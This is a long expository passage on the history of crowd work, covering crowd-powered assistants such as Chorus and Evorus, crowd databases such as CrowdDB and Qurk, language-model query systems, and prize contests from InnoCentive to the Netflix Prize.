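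*Real-Time Captioning by Groups of Non-Experts* (Lasecki, Miller and colleagues, 2012) introduced Scribe, which produced live captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Scribe was meant to be cheaper than professional captioners, who charged $120 to $200 an hour, and more accurate than the speech recognition of the time. An ordinary typist cannot keep up with speech, so several people each typed what they could and software merged the pieces. For example, if one person typed "the heart pumps blood" and another typed "blood to the lungs", the software could join them at the shared word. The captions appeared less than three seconds after each word was spoken. Speech suits dividing the work this way because the words already have an order and nobody has to decide what the caption should say.

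### What happened when Chorus opened to the public

Chorus was a chat assistant whose replies came from a group of workers. Any of them could propose a reply or vote for someone else's, and Chorus sent a reply once 40 per cent of the workers present supported it. Workers earned points for proposing, voting and waiting, and Chorus converted the points into bonus pay. They could read the user's earlier conversations, and a "fact board" listed important details, such as the user's location, so workers who joined late could catch up without reading everything.

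Huang and colleagues opened Chorus to the public in May 2016. In the first month, 59 people had 320 conversations with it, averaging 11 minutes each. Some asked about airline luggage rules or presents for a daughter, and one practised Spanish with a worker who happened to be a native speaker. After the first week, workers first replied after 72 seconds on average, and within two minutes in 88 per cent of conversations.

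Keeping ten workers on retainer around the clock would have cost $115.20 a day, so Chorus recruited a new group for each conversation and put workers on retainer only if a conversation ended before they were needed. Huang and colleagues reported a cost of $28.90 a day, which excludes bonuses. With bonuses, a conversation cost $5.05 on average, or about $52 a day. Later changes cut the cost to $2.29 a conversation, but the average wait for a first reply rose to 110 seconds.

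Ending conversations was surprisingly difficult. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, so Chorus had to decide when a task was over, but people chatting online often just stop replying. Chorus closed a conversation when two workers submitted their HITs, and workers had different ideas of when to do that. Workers repeatedly asked users whether they needed anything else, and one user asked why the assistant kept asking. Another user said nothing for 40 minutes and then typed "Thanks", which started a new conversation and recruited another group of workers. Workers complained about the waiting even though they earned points for it.

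Voting kept out most bad replies, but when only one or two workers had arrived, a reply needed nobody else's support. One worker answered a question about backing up a database with a link to a comedy video, followed by an insult. Another falsely told a user that the system needed to verify their name. Huang and colleagues found only two cases of workers being deliberately abusive or unhelpful, but they also found others who voted for almost everything or filled the fact board with nonsense.

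The workers needed protection too. One user sent them sexual content, hate speech and threats over nearly three conversations. The user apparently thought Chorus was software, and apologised after realising that people were answering. Chorus presented the workers as a single assistant, which hid them from its users, much as Mechanical Turk hid workers from requesters.

The single identity was also hard to maintain. Workers told one user that Chorus was in the United Kingdom and another that it was in Florida. When a user asked who should be the Democratic presidential nominee, the workers gave conflicting answers. They could vote to choose a good reply to a question about luggage, but on politics or religion, often no reply would have the support of most workers.

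### Evorus and the attempt to automate Chorus

Evorus was a version of Chorus designed to need fewer workers over time. Chatbots proposed replies alongside the workers, and one chatbot reused answers from similar points in old conversations. Another program voted on the workers' proposals. The workers could still reject a chatbot's suggestion, and their votes helped the system choose which chatbot to use next time.

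*Evorus* (Huang, Chang and Bigham, 2018) reports a 2017 trial, with 80 users and 281 conversations, that compared periods with and without automation. In the first automated period, chatbots wrote 12.4 per cent of the replies, and workers cast 13.8 per cent fewer votes per reply. The average cost of a reply fell from 21.1 to 14.2 cents.

With automation, however, workers wrote more replies per conversation, 13.58 compared with 12.98 without it, and the chatbots added another 1.93. Multiplying the number of replies by their average cost gives about $2.20 a conversation with automation and $2.74 without, a saving of about 20 per cent. Users also wrote slightly more, so some of the extra replies may reflect longer conversations.

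The most successful chatbot in this period picked stock phrases at random, such as a request for more details, regardless of the conversation. Workers accepted 42 per cent of these phrases, compared with 31 per cent of the replies reused from old conversations and 72 per cent of workers' own proposals. The replies that were easiest to automate therefore contributed least to answering the question.

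Huang and colleagues concluded that automation had not made the conversations worse. Outside raters scored automated conversations slightly higher for satisfaction and comfort, but about a third of a point out of five lower for clarity and responsiveness. The comparison included only about 50 conversations of each kind, so it is weak evidence either way.

By the end of the two-year project, more than 420 people had used Chorus or Evorus in over 2,200 conversations. In *On Automating Conversations* (2019), Huang thought open-ended discussions were especially hard to support. For a question such as which school to attend, a list of facts was not enough to organise the arguments, and workers often disagreed. He still defended starting with people and automating gradually, because users had a working assistant from the first day and workers could catch the software's mistakes.

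### From crowds to AI descriptions and single helpers

Chatbots based on large language models can now hold the kind of conversation that Chorus needed a crowd to hold. VizWiz contributed more directly to later software. It answered more than 100,000 questions for thousands of blind people, though to save money it collected fewer answers to each question and made users wait longer. In 2018, researchers released over 31,000 of these questions, with ten crowd answers to each, as a dataset for training and testing vision models. The photos submitted with the questions were valuable partly because they were often blurred or badly framed, like the photos a model would get from blind users.

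Be My Eyes, which opened in 2015, connects a blind person by live video to one sighted volunteer, without voting or merging answers. It has reached hundreds of thousands of blind and low-vision people, although Huang and colleagues doubted that a service could usually rely on volunteers. The volunteer can also ask the person to move the camera during the conversation, which solves a problem that VizWiz users had complained about.

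In 2023, Be My Eyes added Be My AI, which describes photos and answers questions about them without a volunteer. Robinson (2026), in *App's AI 'Eyes' for Blind Users Fall Short*, reports on a University of Maryland study in which 11 blind people used it for ten days. The researchers analysed 418 interactions. Participants typically asked questions of 10 to 20 words and had to listen to replies more than ten times as long. One woman looking for her keys got a description of everything else as well. A man cooking sausages wanted advice such as to stir them and wait five minutes, but he had to send about four photos to find out when they were done.

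The AI was much faster than the VizWiz crowd but worse at working out why somebody was asking. Participants got better answers when they explained their goal. The study is small and didn't test whether volunteers would have done better, but it suggests why a blind person might still want to talk to a person.

Meta's *Our AI Wearables Are “Changing the Game” for Disabled People* (2026) describes smart glasses whose wearers can ask an AI to describe their surroundings or call a Be My Eyes volunteer. They can also use Be My Eyes to call a trusted friend or relative, or trained staff at companies such as Amtrak and Hilton. These options suit people who would rather not show a stranger their home, or who need help from someone who knows a company's services.

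Aira, a company that connects blind people to trained human assistants, has also added AI. Its chief executive told Semafor that it had no plans to replace any of its few hundred assistants (*How AI is making assistance for the visually impaired more accessible*, 2026). He said some tasks, such as working out how many stairs are left in a staircase, were still too difficult for AI.

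## Databases that ask people, 2011 to 2026

Soylent, VizWiz and Chorus each had their own code for posting tasks, collecting answers and settling disagreements. From about 2011, research groups at Berkeley and ETH Zurich, at MIT and at Stanford tried to build these functions into databases so that programmers wouldn't have to rewrite them for each application. A programmer would describe the information they wanted, and the software would work out what to ask people.

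### Questions that stored data cannot answer

A database keeps information in tables, with a row for each item and a column for each property. A query is a request for the rows that meet certain conditions. Programmers usually write queries in SQL, a language that lets them describe the result they want without giving the steps for finding it.

People with internet access could easily answer some queries that conventional databases cannot, as Franklin, Kossmann and colleagues pointed out in *CrowdDB* (2011). A query for the market value of "I.B.M." returns nothing if nobody has entered the company, because conventional databases follow the closed-world assumption, which treats anything missing from the tables as false or non-existent. The query also returns nothing if the company's row says "International Business Machines", because these databases match text literally. A query for the best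 picture to illustrate business success fails because no column records which picture is best.

Their system, also called CrowdDB, added a few terms to SQL. This query, adapted from their examples, asks for the web addresses of ten computer science departments:

```sql
SELECT university, url FROM department
WHERE name ~= "Computer Science" LIMIT 10;
```

If the programmer has marked `url` as a crowd-filled column and a department has no web address, CrowdDB posts a HIT that shows the university and department names with an empty box for the address. The `~=` operator has workers judge whether two names, such as "CS" and "Computer Science", mean the same thing. If the programmer has marked the whole table as crowd-filled, CrowdDB can also ask workers for departments that are not in it yet, and `LIMIT 10` makes it stop at ten results. `CROWDORDER` has workers rank items by comparing them two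 at a time. CrowdDB generates the web forms itself, takes a majority vote and stores the answers for later queries.

In one test, workers compared the names of the Fortune 100 companies with four alternative names, such as "Big Blue" for IBM, and three workers voted on each comparison. The majority was right about all four names, but the vote was unanimous only for BMW and two to one for the others.

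### Sorting 40 squares

Databases build their answers from a small set of standard operators. A filter keeps the rows that pass a test, a sort puts rows in order, and a join matches rows in one table with rows in another. In *Human-powered Sorts and Joins*, Marcus, Wu and colleagues (2011) described how their system, Qurk, uses people to do all three. In a filter, the simplest of the three, workers look at a photograph and answer a question such as whether the person is a woman. Qurk collects five answers by default. Sorts and joins cost much more, because workers may have to compare every item with every other.

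Forty items form 780 pairs, so five votes on each pair require 3,900 judgments. If workers instead rate each item from one to seven, five ratings per item require only 200 judgments. A conventional sorting program would also need only about 200 comparisons, because once workers have judged A larger than B and B larger than C, it never asks them to compare A with C. But workers can contradict each other, and Marcus and colleagues found that such programs then gave unpredictable results. They therefore had workers compare every pair and ranked the items by how often each one won.

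They tested both methods on 40 squares of different sizes. In each comparison HIT, workers put five squares in order, which settled ten pairs, so the 780 pairs needed 78 HITs. The ratings needed only eight HITs, with five squares in each. Five workers completed each HIT.

The comparisons produced a perfect order. The ratings scored 0.78 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for no relationship. If there are no ties, tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a score of 0.78 means that about 89 per cent of the pairs were in the right order and about 86 pairs were not. Workers had rated each square separately, so they did not have to distinguish it from a slightly larger one.

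A hybrid method recovered most of this accuracy. It started with the order from the ratings, had workers sort five neighbouring squares, then moved six places along the list and repeated. Tau passed 0.95 in fewer than 30 extra HITs, for less than half the cost of comparing all the squares. Moving five places at a time worked badly because five divides evenly into 40, so every later pass compared the same groups of positions.

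Squares have a correct order, but many things people want to sort do not. Marcus and colleagues also asked workers to rank 25 animals, a rock and a dandelion by how much they belonged on Saturn. The workers agreed more than they would have by chance, although the rock came near the beginning in one run, in the middle in another and last in a third. Agreement on a sample of ten items predicted agreement on the whole set well, so a requester could cheaply find out whether a question was too vague to be worth sorting by.

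### Matching photographs and products

For the join, workers matched 30 celebrity portraits with 30 photographs from the 2011 Oscars. Five votes on each of the 900 pairs, at 1.5 cents a vote including Amazon's fee, would cost $67.50. Marcus and colleagues first reduced this by asking workers for each person's gender, hair colour and skin colour, and comparing only photographs with the same answers. In one trial, this avoided 592 comparisons and cut the cost to $27.52, including the extra questions, but lost one real match. Hair colour caused all the lost matches in these trials. Many of the celebrities had dyed hair, and workers often disagreed about its colour.

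The other saving came from batching, which puts several pairs on one page for the same one-cent payment. Marcus and colleagues gave a final cost of $2.70 for both methods together, but they calculated this by dividing $27 by ten, because batching alone could cut costs up to tenfold. Batching also reduced accuracy. When workers saw a three-by-three grid of photographs, a simple majority vote found only about 53 per cent of the matches, compared with 93 per cent for one pair at a time. A method that gave less weight to careless workers recovered most of the difference.

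A later test measured the savings on a complete query. Workers had to search stills from a three-minute film for those in which a given actor was the main focus, and rank them by how flattering they were. The number of HITs fell from 1,116 to 77. Of the 77, 43 were for a filter that counted the people in each still. Without this filter, the whole query would have needed only 54 HITs.

Filtering saved money by removing unnecessary comparisons, but batching did so mostly by paying workers the same cent for more comparisons. One worker who had praised the researchers on a forum for listening to feedback put them in the forum's "Hall of Shame" when a one-cent page grew to five pairs.

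In *CrowdER*, Wang, Kraska and colleagues (2012) used software for the first round of filtering. They wanted to match products listed by two online shops, and only 1,097 of the 1,180,452 possible pairs were real matches. Having three workers check each pair separately, at the 2.5 cents they paid per answer, would have cost about $88,500.

CrowdER scored the similarity of two listings by dividing the number of words they shared by the number of distinct words across both. "iPad Two 16GB WiFi White" and "iPad 2nd generation 16GB WiFi White" share four of seven distinct words, which gives 0.57. It discarded every pair below 0.2 and kept 8,315. It then grouped the products into pages of up to ten, so that workers could check many pairs on each page. The checking took 508 HITs and cost $38.10.

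The software had also discarded 86 real matches, which the workers never saw. A threshold of 0.1 would have kept 79 of them but required 2,033 HITs in total, at about $152. The 1,011 matches that passed the original threshold cost less than four cents each to check. The next 79 would have cost about $1.45 each, even if workers had recognised them all.

The crowd was most useful where software did badly. On the product listings, CrowdER did much better than a trained classifier, but on a list of restaurants the two were equally good. Later methods often assumed that workers were always right so that they could ask even fewer questions. *End-to-End Entity Resolution for Big Data* (2019) warns that these methods amplified any mistakes. For example, if workers say that A matches B and that B matches C, a program can infer that A matches C without asking. But if one of those answers is wrong,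 the program may merge two large, unrelated groups of products.

### Lists with no known end

It is hard to tell when a query for all ice cream flavours is complete, because somebody can usually think of another one. In *Getting It All from the Crowd*, Trushkowsky, Kraska and colleagues (2012) used a method from ecologists, who estimate how many species live on an island from the animals they have trapped. If many species have been trapped only once, there are probably many more that nobody has seen.

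Suppose that 100 answers contain 40 different flavours, 20 of which only one person named. The estimated coverage is

Ĉ = 1 − *f*₁/*n* = 1 − 20/100 = 0.8,

where *f*₁ is the number of flavours named once and *n* is the number of answers. This means that the next answer has about a 20 per cent chance of being new. If every flavour were equally popular, there would be about 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 in total. Since some are much more popular than others, the estimator that Trushkowsky and colleagues preferred adds a correction:

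N̂ = *c*/Ĉ + γ̂² × *n*(1 − Ĉ)/Ĉ.

Here *c* is the number of different flavours found, and γ̂ measures how unevenly popular they are. If γ̂² is 0.4, the estimate rises from 50 to 60.

Trushkowsky and colleagues paid workers one cent for each answer. When they asked for US states, the estimate of the total settled near 50 after 150 answers, although collecting all the states took 225 on average. The estimates for the 192 members of the United Nations were good on average but varied between runs. A few keen workers supplied many countries that nobody else had named, which made the estimates too high. Limiting how many of these answers counted from any one worker reduced the error.

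The estimate of the number of ice cream flavours never stabilised. Trushkowsky and colleagues therefore proposed predicting how many new flavours the next batch of answers would bring, so that the requester could decide whether to pay for it. The table shows predictions from one of their methods. The last column is the workers' pay for the next 100 answers divided by the number of new flavours.

| Answers so far | Predicted new flavours in the next 100 | Actual new flavours | Pay per new flavour |
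|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17.8 | 30 | 3.3 cents |
| 1,500 | 17.8 | 18 | 5.6 cents |
| 2,000 | 15.3 | 12 | 8.3 cents |

The first prediction was far too low, and Trushkowsky and colleagues ran the ice cream experiment only once. But even a rough prediction gives a requester a reason to stop, which CrowdDB's `LIMIT` did not. Luggen et al. (2019), in *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs*, used the same kind of estimator to judge how complete the lists in Wikidata were. Volunteers edit Wikidata, so there was no payment to optimise, but readers might still want to know how much was missing.

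### Choosing between plans

A database can usually carry out an SQL query in several ways, and a program called an optimiser chooses the one it estimates will be fastest. If the query involves asking people, the optimiser also has to account for money and accuracy.

*Deco*, by Parameswaran, Park and colleagues, describes a Stanford system of the same name that let programmers specify different ways of asking for the same data. In a talk, Garcia Molina (2011) gave results for a query that asked for eight Spanish-speaking countries and their capitals. At five cents a task, one way of asking used 240 tasks, cost $12.00 and took two hours. Another used 44 tasks, cost $2.20 and took 15 minutes, and a third used 26 tasks, cost $1.30 and took 11 minutes. The most expensive was presumably the one that asked workers to name any country and only then asked what language people spoke there.

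CrowdDB's designers found that the cheaper and faster of two query plans gave worse answers. Both plans asked workers for professors' details and their departments' phone numbers. Asking for everything on one form cost $0.75 and took 173 minutes, while asking about professors first and departments second cost $0.99 and took 206 minutes. On the single form, workers gave the professor's phone number instead of the department's every time. The two-step plan produced only one wrong number. The workers agreed on the wrong numbers, so a majority vote could not catch the mistake, and an optimiser that compared only time and money would have chosen the single form.

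An optimiser could avoid such mistakes if it could predict how workers would respond, but small changes had large effects. CrowdDB's designers waited about four minutes for the first answer when they posted 25 HITs together, but only seconds when they posted 400. Raising the pay from two to three cents made little difference. In the Qurk experiments, workers took about 20 minutes to finish HITs with five squares on a page and more than an hour with ten. With 20, so few accepted the work that the researchers gave up after several hours. Wang and colleagues got better answers by adding a three-question qualification test, but the product HITs then took 19.9 hours instead of 4.5.

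Both systems therefore used simpler methods. Qurk tried only to minimise the number of HITs, because Marcus and colleagues found accuracy hard to define and delay too variable to predict. CrowdDB used fixed rules, with an optimiser based on estimated costs left for later. In a lecture, *Crowd-Powered Data Management*, Parameswaran recommended thinking of people as "relational data processors" when designing such systems. This view is useful for counting how many questions people are asked, as in the human-oracle model, but the same experiments show how much a worker's speed and accuracy depended on the page, the price and the other tasks on offer.

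### What companies used

Adam Marcus, who had worked on Qurk, and Aditya Parameswaran, who had worked on Deco, later looked at whether any of this had reached industry. For *Crowdsourced Data Management* (Marcus and Parameswaran, 2015), they surveyed 13 companies that used crowd work, including Google, Facebook and Microsoft, and four marketplaces that supplied it. Parameswaran described understanding images, video and text as notoriously hard problems in data science (Moone, 2016, *Parameswaran Investigates Crowdsourcing in the Computer Science Industry*).

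Companies used crowds for much the same work as the researchers had, including matching records, extracting information from websites and processing images, as well as moderating content. But academics and practitioners had worked largely separately for a decade and rarely exchanged techniques. The survey is therefore good evidence of demand for the tasks, but not for databases that planned them automatically. A company that ran the same task for years could adjust its forms and prices by hand, so it would have had less need for software that could plan any query.

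### The same operators with language models

In the 2020s, several of these researchers returned to the idea with language models in place of workers. Palimpzest, a system from MIT, involved Michael Franklin and Tim Kraska from CrowdDB and Samuel Madden from Qurk. Parameswaran and Eugene Wu, another of Qurk's designers, worked on DocETL, a system for analysing large collections of documents. A separate group at Stanford and Berkeley built LOTUS. In 2025, the database company Snowflake added similar operators that use language models to its version of SQL.

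A programmer using LOTUS can write a filter in ordinary language, such as "the review complains about delivery", and LOTUS has a model check each row against it. LOTUS also supports joins and rankings. To save money, it can have a small model handle the clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to a larger model, much as CrowdER sent doubtful pairs to people. It can set the threshold between clear and doubtful cases so that the results probably stay close to what the larger model would have produced alone, though this doesn't protect against the larger model's mistakes.

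Palimpzest's optimiser chooses between models and ways of using them, according to whether the programmer cares most about cost, speed or quality. This is easier than planning for a crowd, because companies publish the price of using their models, and tasks don't wait for hours because the pay is too low to attract workers. Accuracy is still hard to predict. Asking one model the same question five times is a poor substitute for asking five people, since the model's answers are likely to share the same mistakes.

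Comparing every pair in a set of 40 items still takes 780 comparisons, so rating the items first and comparing only those with close ratings can still save money.

DocETL goes further than the crowd databases because it can change how the work is divided. If a model makes too many mistakes on a long document, DocETL can split the document into sections or replace one complicated instruction with several simpler ones. It uses other model calls to generate these changes and evaluate the results on sample documents. Qurk's designers had to do this kind of trial and error themselves, and risked annoying their workers each time they changed the task.

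## Prize contests and broadcast search as the alternative to decomposition, 2001 to 2026

A sponsor can also publish a hard problem whole to many outsiders and pay only for the best answer. Governments did this long before the web. In 1714, the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a reliable way to find a ship's longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the board that judged the entries, insisted that only astronomy could provide one. As Jeppesen and Lakhani recount in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2009), the practical solution was a clock, built by an unknown carpenter and clockmaker named John Harrison. The board needed only a test of success, which was accuracy to within a set fraction of a degree, and did not have to divide the problem or know which field it belonged to.

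### How an InnoCentive challenge ran

InnoCentive, which the drug company Eli Lilly launched in June 2001, made broadcast search a regular service. Firms posted research problems there, most of which their own scientists had already tried to solve, sometimes for years.

In one challenge, a firm wanted a substance that would keep an enzyme stable at high pH. For a challenge like this, the firm's scientists and InnoCentive's staff wrote a statement of two or three pages that scientists in other fields could follow. It gave the criteria for a solution, the deadline and the prize. InnoCentive told its members about new challenges in a weekly email. Anyone could join and read a short summary, but members had to accept terms on confidentiality and ownership before they could see the details. They didn't know who else was working on the problem. In 58 per cent of challenges, solvers had to show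 that their solution worked in practice, while in the rest they only had to submit a written proposal.

InnoCentive removed entries that didn't meet the requirements, and the sponsoring firm's scientists judged the rest without knowing who had sent them. The firm could award one prize, several or none. Before a winner transferred the rights to the firm, InnoCentive checked that the winner's employer would not claim them. Entrants also had protections that Mechanical Turk's workers lacked, since the firm could not use information from entries it had rejected and InnoCentive could audit the firm's laboratories.

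Between 2001 and early 2005, 26 firms posted 166 problems, with an average prize of about $30,000. For each problem, an average of 241 people read the full statement and ten submitted a solution. The firms declared 49 of the problems (29.5 per cent) solved. This is a good result given that the firms' own laboratories had failed to solve most of the problems, although the firms may have posted only those they thought outsiders could solve.

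### Why the best entry matters more than the average

The result of a contest depends on how good the best entrant is, rather than on how good most participants are, as in a majority vote. If entrants work independently and the quality of their entries follows a normal distribution, the expected best of 10 entries is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected best of 100 is 2.51 above it. With a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10, the best entry should score about 65 in a contest with 10 entries and about 75 in one with 100, while the expected average stays at 50.

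The sponsor has to be able to recognise the best entry, because a judge who picks at random gets an average one. The entries also have to differ. If the quality of any two entries has correlation ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the best of 100 entries is only about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, which is worse than the best of 10 independent ones. Shared mistakes therefore limit contests much as they limited voting in the Yahoo hotel experiment.

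Most people who enter prize contests are not paid. InnoCentive's 166 problems drew about 1,640 submissions, of which 75 won a prize. In Jeppesen and Lakhani's survey, winners had spent an average of 112 hours on their solutions, while losers had spent 33.

Adding entrants also gives each one less reason to try. If ten equally good people compete for a $30,000 prize, each can expect to win $3,000, or about $90 an hour for 33 hours of work. With 100 entrants, this falls to about $9 an hour. *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) models both effects together. In the model, each additional entrant adds another chance of an excellent solution but weakens everyone's incentive to produce one.

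### How many people should enter

In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011), Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani measured both effects on TopCoder, a site founded in 2001 that ran programming contests. In its regular competitions, programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and a program scored their answers. The site divided them into groups of up to 20 who competed with one another. Some people signed up but didn't appear, so groups working on the same problem varied in size, nearly always between 15 and 20. This variation gave the researchers something close to an experiment, with 9,661 contests on 645 problems.

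Each additional competitor lowered the average score by about 4.6 points, from a mean of 283. The top score fell by only 0.9 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Each additional competitor lowered the top score by about 5.5 points on problems from a single area, such as simple mathematics, but raised it by about 2.2 points on problems that combined several areas, which made the best approach less obvious.

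Boudreau and colleagues concluded that sponsors should open a contest to everyone only when they are very uncertain how to solve the problem. The theory supports this, but the evidence for the rise in top scores is weak. Judging by the standard errors, an increase of 2.2 points could easily be chance. The recorded top scores were also on average only 30 points above the mean scores, which is surprisingly little for groups of about 18 people whose scores varied widely. Even if entrants tried just as hard, going from 15 to 20 of them would raise the expected top score by only 0.13 standard deviations. The study is therefore little evidence of what happens when a contest grows from 20 entrants to thousands.

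### Solvers from other fields

A large contest can also reach people the sponsor would never have thought to ask. Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed people who had submitted solutions to InnoCentive and received 320 complete replies, including 39 from winners. Respondents rated how far the problem was from their expertise on a scale from one to seven. Those who rated it as further away were more likely to have won, after allowing for factors such as the time they had spent.

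The paper reports that each step on the scale raised the odds of winning by 3.3 per cent. Taken literally, this means somebody entirely outside the field had odds only about 21 per cent better than somebody entirely inside it. The effect would be considerably larger if the figure is in percentage points. Either way, the evidence is thin, because the result was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11) when people who had worked in teams were left out, and because the winners rated their distance from the problem after they had won. Women who submitted solutions were also more likely to win than men. Jeppesen and Lakhani attributed this to talented women being kept out of the scientific establishment, but only seven of the surveyed winners were women.

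Nearly three-quarters of the winners in the survey said they had based their entry at least partly on an existing solution, their own or somebody else's. The losers reported much the same, so using an existing solution doesn't explain why people won. But the result suggests that a contest often finds somebody who already has part of the answer, whereas a crowd workflow is meant to build the answer from the work of people who don't.

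A contest on TopCoder gives stronger evidence that outsiders can solve a specialist problem. *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems* (Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues, 2013) describes the contest, which sought a faster program for analysing antibody genes. Immune cells assemble each of these genes from three segments, with mutations and DNA letters added or lost at the joins. The program had to identify the segments used in each gene.

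The researchers removed all the biology from the problem. They told entrants that each of 100,000 strings of letters combined one piece from each of three known sets, with some letters changed, and asked them to identify the pieces. Entrants got one dataset to practise on. The researchers kept a second for scoring entries during the contest and a third for the final ranking, so that nobody could win by fitting a program to the test data.

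In two weeks, 122 people submitted 654 programs for $6,000 in prizes. None was a computational biologist. Thirty programs beat the 72 per cent accuracy of MegaBLAST, a standard tool, and 16 beat the 77 per cent of a program that one of the researchers had written for the task. Eight reached 80 per cent, close to the maximum possible on that data. On a million sequences, the fastest entries took 16 seconds, compared with about 47 minutes for the researcher's program and more than four hours for MegaBLAST.

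These are impressive results, although MegaBLAST is a general tool not designed for this task, and the test used simulated genes. Lakhani and colleagues also disclosed that two of them had financial ties to TopCoder. *Advancing Computational Biology and Bioinformatics Research Through Open Innovation Competitions* (2019) describes three later contests that also improved on established algorithms. It presents them as highlights, so we can't infer from them how often such contests fail.

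The entrants reported 2,684 hours of work, which puts their average pay at about $2.24 an hour. That is close to the usual estimates for Mechanical Turk, even though the entrants were skilled programmers and most of them received nothing. Many people on TopCoder also competed for their public rating, which some employers used in hiring. Only about a third of its regular algorithm contests offered cash.

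### The Netflix Prize

In 2006, the film rental company Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could make its predictions of customers' ratings 10 per cent more accurate. According to Boudreau and colleagues, 5,169 individuals and teams submitted entries. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, an alliance of teams that had started as rivals, won in 2009. Its entry used a kind of averaging to blend the predictions of hundreds of models. Because the models made different mistakes, their combined predictions were more accurate than those of the best single model.

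Netflix never deployed the full blend. Its engineers Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico explained in 2012 that the company was using two algorithms from an earlier stage of the contest. It had tested some of the later methods, but the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. Netflix had also moved from mailing DVDs to streaming, where predicted ratings mattered less and the company could see what people watched.

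The contest produced what Netflix asked for, but the rules rewarded only accuracy, so entrants had no reason to keep their systems simple. Netflix also had to set the target in 2006, and its business changed before anyone reached that target. A contest has the same weakness as a fixed workflow, in that nobody working on the problem can change the goal.

### Ten red balloons

In 2009, the American defence research agency DARPA placed ten red weather balloons around the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to find them all. A team from MIT found them in 8 hours and 52 minutes. *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010) explains how the team recruited almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours.

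The team set aside $4,000 of the prize for each balloon. The finder would get $2,000, whoever recruited the finder $1,000, whoever recruited that person $500, and so on. Because each payment was half the one before, the total stayed below $4,000 no matter how long the chain became.

In an ordinary contest, people have a reason not to tell their friends, who might win instead. Under this scheme, they could earn money if a friend, or a friend of that friend, found a balloon. The finder's share didn't depend on the length of the chain, so finders gained nothing by leaving out whoever had recruited them. A finder could cheat, though, by recruiting an invented person and reporting the balloon under that name, which would earn $3,000 instead of $2,000. Pickard and colleagues found no sign that anybody had succeeded in this.

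False sightings were a bigger problem. *Impossible by Conventional Means* (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2020) reports that the team looked at the photographs people sent as proof and compared the location of each sender's internet address with where the sender claimed to be.

The balloon-hunting teams competed with each other, but the winning team divided the search among its members. The search was easy to divide because people only had to look around where they were, and a sighting in one state didn't depend on a sighting in another. DARPA's Shredder Challenge of 2011, in which teams reassembled shredded documents, was much harder to divide. Whether a scrap is in the right place depends on the scraps around it, and a saboteur can quickly undo other people's work. A member of the MIT balloon team led the best crowdsourced entry, which never finished the challenge, partly because of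 a coordinated attack.

### Contests and decomposition compared

Good and Su (2013), in *Crowdsourcing for Bioinformatics*, distinguish microtasks from "megatasks", single problems that might take an expert weeks or months. Microtasks require many ordinary workers, whereas the sponsor of a megatask uses a contest to find a few exceptional people.

| | Decomposition | Contest |
|---|---|---|
| Who divides the problem | The designer, before the work starts | Each entrant, in any way they like |
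| What the sponsor must specify | The steps and how to combine the results | The goal, the test and the prize |
| Checking | Votes or reviews of each piece | Experts or a program judge whole entries |
| Who bears the cost of failed attempts | Mostly the requester | Mostly the entrants |
| Most suitable work | Many easy, separate tasks | A few hard problems with answers that someone can test |

The main advantage of a contest is that the sponsor doesn't need to know how to solve the problem. A TurKit programmer had to decide what to ask and in what order, while InnoCentive's clients only had to describe what they wanted. Each entrant could also see the whole problem, so an idea about one part could change their approach to another. Checking entries is harder, though. A Soylent voter could judge a sentence in seconds, but someone has to test an enzyme stabiliser in a laboratory. If there is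 no clear test, the judges need to be experts and may need a lot of time. In 1418, Florence held a contest for the design of its cathedral dome, and the organisers deliberated for more than a year before choosing Filippo Brunelleschi's proposal.

Contests also depend on decomposition. Jeppesen and Lakhani point out that a firm can use an outside market only after it has stated the problem clearly and decided what would count as a solution. The firm that needed an enzyme stabiliser had presumably already separated this problem from a larger project, and would have to fit the answer back in. The sponsor of a contest has to do this work itself, and it is often the hardest part of the job.

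TopCoder deliberately combined contests with decomposition. For its commercial clients, it split software projects into stages such as specification, architecture, component design, development, assembly and testing, and held contests for them. Winners earned between $450 and $1,300 per contest. In 2009, more than 11,000 programmers competed in 1,425 contests for 47 clients. Software suits this arrangement because a specification can define exactly what a component must do, and testers can then check that component separately. Through the specification and assembly contests, entrants also did some of the planning and joining. At InnoCentive, clients occasionally combined partial solutions from different people into a complete one.

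### Contests in the age of language models

The contest sites lasted, though under new owners. Google bought Kaggle, the best-known site for machine-learning contests, in 2017. Wazoku, a British company that sells software for managing ideas, bought InnoCentive in 2020.

In *The Crowdless Future?*, Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could replace the human crowd in a contest for business ideas that would reduce waste by reusing materials. The contest attracted 125 human solvers, and the researchers prompted the model for competing ideas. They then had 300 people rate a selection from 234 proposals. The human ideas were more novel, both on average and when only the most novel ideas from each source were compared, but the raters scored the model's ideas higher for overall quality, feasibility and value.

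These opinions were based on written proposals, and a well-written proposal can describe a bad business. The result on novelty may matter more to a sponsor who wants only one exceptional idea. The model did better when the researchers told it to make each idea different from its previous ones, as expected from the calculation about correlated entries.

Programming contests provide a stricter test, because a program scores the answers. In July 2025, an OpenAI model came second in a ten-hour final held by the Japanese site AtCoder, narrowly losing to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. Two months later, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, while the best student team solved 11.

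Both contests scored entries automatically. Automatic scoring also lets a sponsor run a model thousands of times and keep the best answer. The sponsor then pays for the failed attempts, and nobody has to work for weeks without pay. This approach is much less useful when each test is slow or expensive, as it was for Harrison's clocks, which had to be tested at sea.

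## The 2013 agenda for complex crowd work

By 2013, TopCoder and InnoCentive were paying outsiders for difficult work, but most tasks on Mechanical Turk still paid a few cents and offered workers little chance of promotion. In *The Future of Crowd Work*, Kittur and colleagues set out a research agenda for getting paid crowds to do complex work and making that work a good job.

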